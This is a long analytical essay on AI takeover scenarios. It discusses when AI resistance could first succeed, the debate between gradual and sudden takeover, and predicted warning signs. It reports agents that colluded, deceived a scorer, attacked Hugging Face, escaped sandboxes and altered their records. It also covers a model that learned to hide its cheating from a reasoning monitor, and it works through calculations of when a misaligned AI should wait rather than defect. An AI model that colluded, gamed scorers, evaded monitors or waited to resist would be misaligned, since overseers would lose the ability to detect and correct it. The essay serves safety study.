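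Long-running agents weaken the first condition most. An agent that works on a project for days has to make plans, recover from setbacks and keep access to the resources it needs, which matters little for a ten-minute translation task. An agent that directs a team of others also closely resembles Ngo's overseer. A takeover would require these skills, but an agent can have them without having a goal that outlasts the project. The cheating that Redwood Research describes in current systems is mostly an attempt to score well on the task at hand. Most agents may still have no long-range goals, but developers can no longer infer this from the length of the agents' tasks.

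The second condition looks weak in practice, though the argument behind it still stands. A team of copies of one model that share a history and can exchange messages is nearly the opposite of what Drexler recommends. In July 2026, according to METR, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined in an attack on another company. This shows that AI systems can act together when conditions favor it, but not that they would under Drexler's conditions. Developers could still use critics from several companies, erase their memories between tasks and restrict what they can send each other. Competition makes it easier to find different models to use as critics, although models trained on much of the same data may share some flaws.

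Competition also gives the third condition its best support. While several companies have models of similar ability, an attacker that uses one of them may face defenders that use another. This helps only if the defenders have installed their protections, and the balance may not last. If the leading company is three months ahead and AI makes its research ten times faster, it can make thirty months of progress at the old pace within that lead. A three-month lead, which means little today, could then let one system overpower the rest. The defenders' models would also be of no use if they joined the attack.

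Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where METR's estimate implies that AI is already speeding up research ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The argument is much stronger for mines, factories and power stations, which still need people to run them, so AI is not yet self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

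## Whether gradual scenarios contain a threshold anyway

If people keep running the mines and power stations for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no obvious day on which AI becomes dangerous. But there is a short argument that any scenario in which AI systems end up in control contains a decisive moment, even if its author never mentions one.

1. At the start of the story, an attempt by AI systems to take control would almost certainly fail.
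2. By the end, it would almost certainly succeed.
3. For any success chance in between, such as 50%, there is therefore a first time at which an attempt would have at least that chance.
4. Whatever people saw AI systems do before that time, they saw while an attempt was less likely than that to succeed.

The argument works however slowly AI improves and however many systems there are. It also works if change is sudden. If a new model raises the chance that resistance succeeds from 20% to 70% overnight, that chance passes 50% that night. The chance can fall again later, for example when a war ends, but that doesn't change when it first passed 50%.

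If AI systems could win by the end of a gradual scenario, there is still a first moment when they could, just as a growing child reaches 150 centimeters on some particular day. That moment matters because a misaligned AI may be waiting for good odds before it resists. People dispute whether AI systems would really win by the end of a given scenario, and whether any of them is waiting.

### How a smooth rise ends in a sudden attack

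Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued for a gradual view in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an example from one of the replies, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will attack when that chance reaches 23%. For 22 days everything looks fine. On day 23 the AI launches an all-out attack, although its abilities grew no faster that day than on any other.

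The company might try to provoke an early attack by convincing the AI that its chance of success is five points higher than it is. The AI would then attack on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the company survives, it has a hostile AI to study. But the company doesn't know in advance that the AI is waiting for a 23% chance, and the commenter couldn't say what the company should do after the attack to make the AI behave when its odds are higher.

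Misleading the AI about its chances also works badly if the AI is patient. An AI that waits until it believes it has a 90% chance of success would still have an 85% chance if the company had misled it by 5 points. To make it attack when it would probably lose, the company would have to mislead it by more than 40 points.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sides of the threshold Before and After. Before is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After is the period when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, under conditions they could never safely test.

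The website for their book compares this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, and he would never have the option of sending the army to intimidate parliament. With a good enough theory of how an AI thinks, researchers could try to fake the real situation. But the theory would be untested, and a superintelligence may think differently from the systems they studied.

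Collier's *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. She thinks the book's claim that there will be only one depends on today's systems being too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything, which would require a radical break that the book hardly defends. Max Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that people trying to deflect an asteroid could use everything they already know about spacecraft and still have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. Harms adds that the book's argument doesn't depend on one system racing ahead, since it allows for thousands of AI systems waiting until they could win together.

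Christiano had already given probably the best reply from someone who expects gradual change. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He expects developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to keep working across one enormous leap. Researchers can also study weaker systems that deliberately try to look aligned. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes the world he has in mind, where each advance is small and several developers adopt it and use it widely before the next one arrives.

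Christiano also doubts that AI systems could hide their abilities for long. Training rewards impressive work, so it selects against a system that holds back. By the time an AI could invent an overwhelming weapon, earlier systems would have invented something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument, but it is weaker when applied to hidden goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its work extremely well and still plots against its developers.

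He also concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may never force them to solve it. He thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one where it controls robots everywhere. Someone who expects gradual technical progress can therefore still expect a sudden loss of control.

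The argument about thresholds supports Harms in that, if AI systems become able to win and one of them tries, there will be a first failure that people can't correct. It also supports Christiano, because it doesn't show that lessons learned earlier will stop working. Another commenter on Barak's essay compared those lessons to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too.

### The gap between hiding and winning

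In his reply to Barak, Ryan Greenblatt explains why the lessons might not carry over. He thinks researchers will probably be able to study AI systems that hide their intentions, but he worries about a period when systems can hide them reliably and can't yet resist successfully.

Suppose capability comes in levels, and systems can reliably hide their plans from level 6 and could take over at level 10. Researchers can catch and study plotting systems only up to level 5, so what they learn has to keep working for five more levels without a confirmed example. Slower progress gives them more time to think but doesn't produce examples at levels 6 to 9. Better detectors would produce some. If systems couldn't reliably hide their plans until level 9, the lessons would have to carry over only two levels. Greenblatt also suggests creating systems that don't share goals with other AIs, because they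 would have less reason to wait for an ally to win and might take risks or accept deals.

Even if the lessons do carry over, passing the threshold safely once doesn't end the risk. One reader compared the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once. If developers build a more powerful superintelligence every year, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned and taking over, people have only a 35% chance of getting through ten years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each year, their chance of never losing is about 81%. Calling the problem "one shot" obscures the difference between constant and falling risk. Lessons from systems that could have won but didn't try may matter as much as lessons from before the threshold.

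### What small defections reveal

Barak's main objection is that AI systems would reveal their intentions in smaller ways first. His version of the story replaces Bob the pretend dictator with many Bobs who do real work, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as mayors and governors. To take people by surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. He expects a series of increasingly large failures, and thinks that if people lose, they will have missed many chances to prevent it rather than one.

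This seriously challenges the last step of the argument. Before the decisive moment, an AI that tried to take over the world would probably fail, but one that tried to steal some computing time might succeed. If an AI could safely steal computing time and doesn't, it has passed a small but real test.

However, a larger prize can make an AI behave well in small matters. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of secretly gaining control of its company, which it values at 0.05, while control of the world is worth 1. If people catch it, it loses everything. If they don't, its chance of eventually getting the world stays the same. With a 60% chance of getting the world, seizing the company is worth 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.52, which is less than the 0.60 from waiting, so it leaves the company alone. With only a 2% chance, seizing the company is worth 0.056 and waiting is worth 0.02, so it acts. The two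 options are equal at 20%. In this example, watching for small crimes would miss the most dangerous AI systems, because only those with less than a 20% chance of getting the world have reason to commit them.

In partial reply, Barak argues that a system with poor prospects would wait only if it cared about what its successors achieved. He finds it unlikely that a model would pass up control of a decent-sized company so that a later model could control the world. He also points out that there will be many copies from several companies. If ten copies separately attempt escapes that each have a 90% chance of going unnoticed, there is a 65% chance that people catch at least one. But copies that share a goal might leave the attempt to one of them.

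*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the damage AIs do may not grow in proportion to their ability, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. Kokotajlo told Barak that he also expects continuous progress, but so fast that no AI will seize its company's data center and get caught before another AI can seize everything. If several did get caught, he says, people would have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful. He thought their main disagreement might be over Barak's hope that each generation of AI will be better aligned than the last. Tests miss some kinds of misalignment, so each generation may look better aligned while those kinds get worse.

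### Can one project pull ahead in a faster world?

Gradual progress might still let a single AI project reach the threshold alone. Kokotajlo argued for this in 2019, but he withdrew a key step of the argument in his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

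He thought it plausible that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead was enough to take over the world. If progress became ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a project that kept one for a few years, or a misaligned AI that had gained control of the project, might be able to take over the world.

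His mistake was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and a company needs a thirty-year lead, or 3,000 discoveries. If it has 300 secret discoveries, it is three years ahead, a tenth of what it needs. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead is enough, but that lead is still 3,000 discoveries. The company's 300 now put it less than four months ahead, which is still a tenth of what it needs, so a uniform speedup doesn't increase its advantage.

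The company would gain from the faster pace only if it stayed three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The leader's head start stays constant in the same way if each project relies on its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

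Kokotajlo now thinks that this works strongly against a decisive lead when many groups share in the progress, but he hasn't ruled one out. He thinks a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. The company also wouldn't have to defeat the American government in a war if it could take over the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

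The correction is less reassuring about AI systems as a group. If every AI project becomes ten times faster, they all gain on people, who still think at their old speed, even though none gains on its rivals. Evenly shared progress makes it less likely that one system could win alone, but it does much less to prevent a time when many systems could win together.

By 2021, Kokotajlo was more worried about the second possibility. He thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of Christiano's breakdown story, and he treated phrases like "correlated automation failure" as euphemisms for a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect and form a new coalition.

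### Shulman's missing armies

Carl Shulman had made a similar complaint in the discussion of *What failure looks like*. He thought Christiano's wording would systematically mislead readers into imagining a future without robot armies. By that stage, Shulman argued, any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with people would control military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. As evidence that the wording misled readers, he cited a Vox article that summarized the measurement story as one about people becoming irrelevant, and the breakdown story as one in which persuasive machines go on giving advice after society collapses.

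Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the end state clear. But he expected people to lose well before a robot army could defeat all of humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in an outright war. He worried that talk of armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. It might also make the technical problem look too easy. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, but that these systems could still steer society somewhere nobody wanted to go.

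Shulman replied that AI systems end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that readers need to know this to understand where the story is going. We can also use his point to examine any gradual scenario. Suppose most people want their power back, pass a law to shut the AI systems down, and send engineers to do it. A scenario in which the loss of power is permanent has to explain what stops them.

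If automated police stop the engineers, there was a first moment when the police could probably have done so, and the author has left it out. If nothing stops the engineers, people haven't lost control for good. If the engineers turn back because the country would starve without the machines, there is a point of no return, but no AI system has to defect. If the systems have deceived everyone, so that nobody ever calls for a shutdown, that deception is a defection, and there was a first moment when it would probably have worked.

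### If some AI systems stay loyal

The claim that AI systems would win by the end may be false. In the same discussion, Christiano said that even if alignment fails, people will most likely have solved enough of it to build AI systems that would help defend them against other AI systems. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

Shulman thought such halfway outcomes were unstable. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it to make better aligned AI and repair most of the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would go on to lose almost everything. He could imagine one kind of exception, a patchwork of states. For instance, AI systems and their robot armies might take over America and China while Japan's remained loyal, and both kinds of state might survive.

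Loyal defender AIs could keep every hostile AI's chance of success below 50% forever. But if people come to depend on them completely, the defenders could probably take over, as Safer-4 could in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The threshold then still exists, and people are safe because the defenders don't want to take over. To remove the threshold, people would need an independent way to stop the defenders, or defenders so different from each other that no group capable of winning would ever defect together.

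### A date that nobody can read off

In the patchwork world, the decisive moment has already passed for Americans but may never come for the Japanese. Barak also objects that "taking over" is badly defined. A hostile group already controls North Korea, and most countries don't want to risk a nuclear war to change that. He asks whether an AI would count as having taken over if it controlled a country like that, or even a company whose power then grew over time.

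These cases don't refute the argument, because an author can specify what an AI would have to control and then ask when it could first take control. But they do mean there are several thresholds. An AI might be able to take over a company in 2028, a small nuclear state in 2030 and the world in 2033. If people could take the company back, losing it would be a warning. Losing the nuclear state might be permanent for its citizens but still leave everyone else time to prepare.

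People also can't measure precisely how likely AI resistance is to succeed. If the chance rises by one percentage point a month and their estimates may be off by 15 points in either direction, they can place the 50% mark only within a period of two and a half years. A government that needs two years to build manual backups for the power grid has to start two years before that period begins, which may be more than three years before the chance reaches 50%.

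AIs may not change their behavior at the 50% mark, either. Each acts on its own estimate of its chances and its own tolerance for risk, so with many different systems, attempts at resistance could be spread over years before and after that point.

### Which gradual scenarios escape the argument

Drexler's services scenario avoids the threshold if all three of his conditions hold, because no group of AI systems with plans of its own could win. Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario avoids it for as long as people really keep control of what matters, but they make no promise about what happens after that, so their scenario may only postpone the threshold.

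The slower versions of Critch's Production Web have a point of no return, but no AI in them is behaving well while it waits for that point. The past is therefore a much better guide than it would be with a treacherous AI. If machines have taken over another tenth of the food supply every year, they will probably take over another tenth next year, and people can work out when a shutdown would do too much harm to be an option. The same is true of *Gradual Disempowerment* as long as its institutions only stop needing people. If its automated police would refuse an order to hand power back, the scenario also needs a moment when such resistance could first succeed.

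Several other scenarios spread the threshold over time. In Christiano's breakdown story, its timing depends on events, and a war can bring it forward by years. In his 2021 story, AI systems gradually gain the ability to corrupt the sensors as people lose the ability to tell true warnings from false ones. Each story still has a point before which a joint defection would probably fail and after which it would probably succeed, but people living through it could not tell which month it fell in.

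The measurement story does not describe the threshold. It ends with people unable to change course, and Christiano explained only in the discussion that a takeover by force would follow fairly soon. Similarly, Alexander's story of many AI systems under one law continues past the point where people could no longer win a war, but does not identify that point.

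## The warning signs predicted and the record so far

Even if people can't tell in which month a threshold will be crossed, they can watch for the events that are supposed to come before it. In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios. For each one, they asked when people would lose the ability to recover and how many accidents would happen first.

Clarke and Martin liken a training goal to a set of camera feeds. An AI system learns to make the feeds look good and ignores everything off camera. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant score the AI that runs it only on output. The AI may let waste run into the river, and the neighbors will soon notice the dead fish. If the owners also score it on complaints and river water tests, it has to prevent the spill or hide it, and hiding it takes much more skill.

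Cruder goals lead to more and worse accidents because they penalize a system for fewer kinds of damage. They also bring the point of no return closer, because a system can seize control sooner if it doesn't have to keep everything looking good while it does so.

| Scenario | When people can no longer recover | What they would see first |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI suddenly becomes superintelligent | After its burst of self-improvement | Little or nothing they have time to act on |
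| Flash Economy | In the second year | Mostly benefits, and little time for repairs |
| Measurement story | At no single point | Few visible disasters |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Sooner than in the measurement story | Many small disasters, each followed by a repair |
| Production Web | Sooner again | More accidents, and worse ones |
| Breakdown story | Sooner still, during a war or other crisis | A series of growing disasters |
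| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | When one AI can defeat all opposition | Not specified |

The order of the four slow stories in the middle assumes all else is equal. The measurement story has no single point in this table because Clarke and Martin, unlike Christiano, read it as a loss of control without a takeover.

A slow scenario with many accidents is plausible only if people have a reason to keep using the systems that cause them. Clarke and Martin propose competitive pressure, which must be stronger the more accidents there are. A fast scenario needs no such reason, because people have no time to react. How companies and governments respond to accidents is therefore also evidence about which scenarios are likely. If a few bad incidents were enough to halt the release of new systems, the Production Web would look much less likely.

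A lack of accidents is harder to interpret. The prediction assumes that developers release systems that can't yet foresee that an accident would get them shut down. In Christiano's 2021 story, a factory's AI and its auditors fake a good quarter and people catch them. If both systems could plan far enough ahead, they might realize that the fraud would come out and decide to wait. Accidents can also make matters worse, for instance if a failure in a country's defenses leaves it weaker and its people less willing to cooperate.

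### Seventy-five researchers and no favorite

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, asking which of these dangers they found most likely, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then divided the probability among a hostile superintelligence, Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

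The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed much more than these medians suggest. Nearly two thirds rated at least three of the scenarios at 10% or less, but every scenario had at least one respondent who considered it 70% likely or more. On average, answers were between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. The average distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer.

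The median respondent gave the three takeover stories a combined 50%. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence story since entering the field, though some may have come to expect another disaster first.

The survey's designers acknowledged that some scenarios overlapped and that the definition of a catastrophe could include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Respondents typically rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also didn't ask about warning signs. Respondents spread their estimates over scenarios that predict very different numbers of accidents, so in 2020 the field had no agreed list of signs to check against later events.

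### Failures that stay close to the task

Barak returned to the subject in July 2026 with *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI. He thinks current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". When a user asks for X, a model may do a narrow version of X that misses the point, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously cared about. It doesn't pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own.

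If he is right, AI systems can monitor each other. A monitor with bounded misalignment may miss something, but it won't collude with the system it is watching. Adding monitors or giving them more time to think should therefore help. Developers can also use their strongest model as the monitor, instead of a weaker one they trust more. None of this would work if the models shared a hidden agenda.

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. He can't rule out the *AI 2027* scenario, but he expects people to see warning signs if the world is on that path. His main evidence that it isn't yet is that models can already carry out long plans without scheming. For example, when an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. One possible objection is that models are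 already scheming too well to get caught. Barak's answer is to monitor models throughout training, so that researchers have a chance to notice scheming while a model is still bad at it.

He also doubts that misalignment will stay at its present level as each generation of AI helps to build the next. In an example with invented numbers, if misalignment shrinks by 5% per generation, about a third of it is left after twenty generations. If it grows by 5%, it reaches more than two and a half times its original level. A company whose tests are accurate only to within 10% couldn't tell after one generation whether misalignment was shrinking or growing. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. But he says in his notes that he hasn't defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it is the main kind today, and that it may not last as models become more capable.

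### A disaster with no single cause

Barak guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI ends badly, it will be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to one cause. He compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. This slows data center construction, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for rich customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government stops the public release of new models. From then on, the best systems work only on national security and further AI research. China begins a secret project of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

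People make the fatal decision in this story, and the AI systems involved could be fully obedient, so it doesn't need a moment when AI resistance could first succeed. It is also hard to test in advance, because job losses, public anger and tension between great powers would fit both Barak's guess and a decade that ended well. His one fairly specific sign is that the public learns about the secret systems' abilities when a few of them act in the outside world without permission. A real example of this occurred in July 2026.

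### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. It had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

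The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early, simpler explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Both motives fit Barak's description, because everything the agents did was about the test they had been given. The attack therefore supports scenarios in which systems pursue measurable scores, especially Christiano's measurement story and his 2021 story. It also fits Clarke and Martin's expectation that crude goals lead to conspicuous accidents. Still, the attack on Hugging Face was real, and Barak warns that bounded misalignment can do great harm.

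The attack fits less well with his view that models won't collude. Agents with different tasks helped each other, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents would need this kind of cooperation to gain what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage. But the agents in the attack all believed they faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would help the others. A monitor that scored well by catching cheats would not have had this reason to join them, and the incident doesn't show whether one would have joined anyway.

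The incident also doesn't show whether the system wanted a high score for its own sake or as a route to influence, as in the breakdown story, because either kind of system might cheat on an impossible test. A patient system like Agent-4 would have had good reason to stay out of such a conspicuous attack, so the absence of such a system from the record is only weak evidence that none exists.

Most of the 500 or so agents that communicated but didn't attack were not refusing to take part. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board had joined in. One agent declined after recognizing the activity as malicious, and a reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted to know its name so that people could honor it. Nobody could tell from an agent's behavior alone whether it cared about Hugging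 Face or was afraid of getting caught.

The investigators could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, as well as see their behavior. Agent-4, the system in *AI 2027*, reasons in a form that people can't read. *AI 2027* says the first systems to automate AI research might instead still reason in mostly honest English. That would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic. The real agents of July 2026 were closer to this version in this respect. But some of them looked for ways to alter their own records, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read those records. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

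METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that some of its judgment calls reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. One reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that plane crash investigators have.

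The investigation also left out earlier incidents in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Those would be natural places to look for evidence of a goal that persisted beyond a single test.

### Dozens of incidents out of how many?

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

These cases favor scenarios in which many small failures come before any large one, such as Christiano's 2021 story. They also support Barak's earlier argument that AI systems would give themselves away in small matters first. But they are weak evidence against a treacherous turn, because Bostrom's version also includes years of accidents, which investigators blame on poor judgment while a more capable system behaves perfectly.

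A list of incidents doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse. If a company's agents cause 10 incidents in a million tasks in the spring and 20 in four million tasks in the fall, the number of incidents has doubled but the rate has halved. The count also depends on how hard the company looks and how much it chooses to publish. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which would at least make it possible to compare one year with the next.

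A full account of an incident can also come late. METR published its investigation about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI 2027*, people's last plausible chance to keep control ends only about three months after Agent-4 arrives, so a similar delay would use up about half of that time.

Some incidents look more like preparation for resistance. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents have escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

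An AI agent might try to escape its sandbox as part of a planned takeover, or only because escaping would improve its score. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether the agent still tries to escape when doing so wouldn't improve its score. METR has called for investigations of this kind into the "motives" behind serious incidents and the training that produced them, ideally by independent researchers. Even a good explanation might not settle what to do next, since training the behavior away could teach an agent to hide it.

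### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment that Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already run on that last problem. They had caught a model cheating on its tasks, partly because its reasoning included the words "let's hack", as *AI 2027* mentions. They then penalized a model in training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

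Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved. The researchers discovered what had happened because they also checked what the model did. They advise developers not to put strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI's experiment is the clearest support so far for Christiano's worry that correcting visible failures may teach systems to hide them. *AI 2027* raises the same worry about AI systems that continue to reason in English. Developers might train the reasoning to look nice, and the systems might then learn to send each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. The model in the experiment didn't do anything so elaborate, but it was under similar pressure.

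Training may simply have made the model less likely to write certain sentences while leaving its habit of taking shortcuts in place, so the result doesn't show that the model decided to conceal anything. Such a habit would be enough to mislead a monitor in Christiano's 2021 story, where no system needs a secret long-term goal. The breakdown story and *AI 2027* need systems that hide things for a reason, and the experiment can't show whether this model had one.

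### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numerical predictions for its own team to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress through 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. If that pace continued, it would take about 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. The team then added roughly another year because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

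The overall figure combines very different results. The team predicted that the best score on a standard coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted.

The measured pace of progress also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Growth in the length of coding tasks AI can handle was at 104% of the pace expected from a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

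Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from dropping some older predictions, including the ones about mid-2025 test scores, where the story had done badly. The team also recorded new misses. As far as it knew, China hadn't merged its AI companies into one national effort, and the survey the team used to track public concern about AI showed no increase.

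The team's forecasts moved back toward the story's timeline during the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the later grading, a pace of 75% implied a date of mid-2027, a few months after the story's March 2027.

A good score on these numbers is weak support for the rest of the story, because other forecasters expected much the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey that helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The survey's respondents also overestimated the coding test score, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Someone who thought AI would never resist its developers could have extrapolated the same trends and done as well.

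The graded numbers also don't measure what matters most here, which is whether an AI would hide its goals or wait for better odds. The team says that its forecast through 2026 mainly extrapolates existing trends, and that its later forecasts are much less certain because AI has by then begun to speed up its own development.

One important warning sign appeared earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, no AI system attacks another company in 2026. The following January, OpenBrain's safety team worries that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself if it wanted to, but nobody knows whether it would want to. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date, even though AI progress in general was behind the scenario's schedule. This is some evidence for the slower scenarios with many early accidents. It may also mean that developers gave persistent agents difficult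 tasks sooner than *AI 2027* predicted.

### Predicting a stronger player's moves

When its story reaches the committee's vote in October 2027, *AI 2027* warns that it is now guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best people in most fields. It compares this to predicting "the chess moves of a player who is much better than us".

A strong argument that a misaligned superintelligence would win may tell us very little about what it would do first, especially if it can choose what people see. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing, but he can't reliably predict her moves. If he could, he would play about as well as she does. Predicting a warning sign is more like predicting one of those moves than predicting who will win.

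The comparison is less of a problem for predictions about weaker systems. People can often understand why today's agents cheat, and they can repeat the situation to see whether the agents do it again. Predictions about their behavior are also easier to prove wrong. Readers could reasonably trust a scenario's account of early accidents more than its account of a superintelligence's plans.

The team chose to describe particular moves anyway. It ran about 25 role-playing exercises, got comments from more than 100 people, and found that having to be concrete revealed questions it would have missed in a general argument. This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't make any one sequence of moves likely.

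### The branches that get written

A published scenario also reflects how much its writers could practically revise. Lifland told AXRP that the story has one leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but the team kept the single leader because changing it would have affected the whole plot. In its grading of the scenario, the team estimated that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, rather than the three to nine months in the story.

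Lifland thinks a closer race would probably shrink the gap between what a company's AI can do internally and what the public can see, which could give outsiders earlier warning. A closer race might also make the companies more reckless, since they would be racing each other as well as China.

Dates were hard to change for the same reason. Moving the story to 2028, or making takeoff half as fast, would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team's forecasts of when AI would arrive and how fast it would improve influenced the order of events, but Lifland said they mainly explained the team's reasoning and didn't determine the story's dates. He also thought the story probably had too few wild events, but said each one would have given critics something improbable to attack.

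For the hopeful ending, the team also spent some time trying to write a version in which people needed longer than two or three months to solve alignment and still succeeded, but it couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Such outcomes may be unlikely because they require so much cooperation between governments, or the team may just not have thought of the right one. It later described a ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, but as advice rather than a prediction.

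These choices make published scenarios a poor sample of possible futures. A story with one leading company is easier to follow than a story with five, and an attack gives the story an ending, which a slow loss of influence doesn't. Veld likewise chose a negotiated settlement over a world war largely because it was easier to work out. If most published scenarios contain a single AI that turns on people at a definite time, the needs of storytelling may explain this as much as evidence about AI does.

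Lifland told AXRP that the team had no model of alignment comparable to its model of takeoff. The team probably made Agent-4 misaligned because most of them already expected misalignment, and Lifland said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The team also hadn't thought much about how long the AI would wait before attacking, so the two and a half years between the point of no return and the attack are not a considered estimate.

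Lifland isn't convinced that the attack would come. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, though many of his co-writers were close to 50% when they wrote the story. If such an AI let people live, they might never see an open attack.
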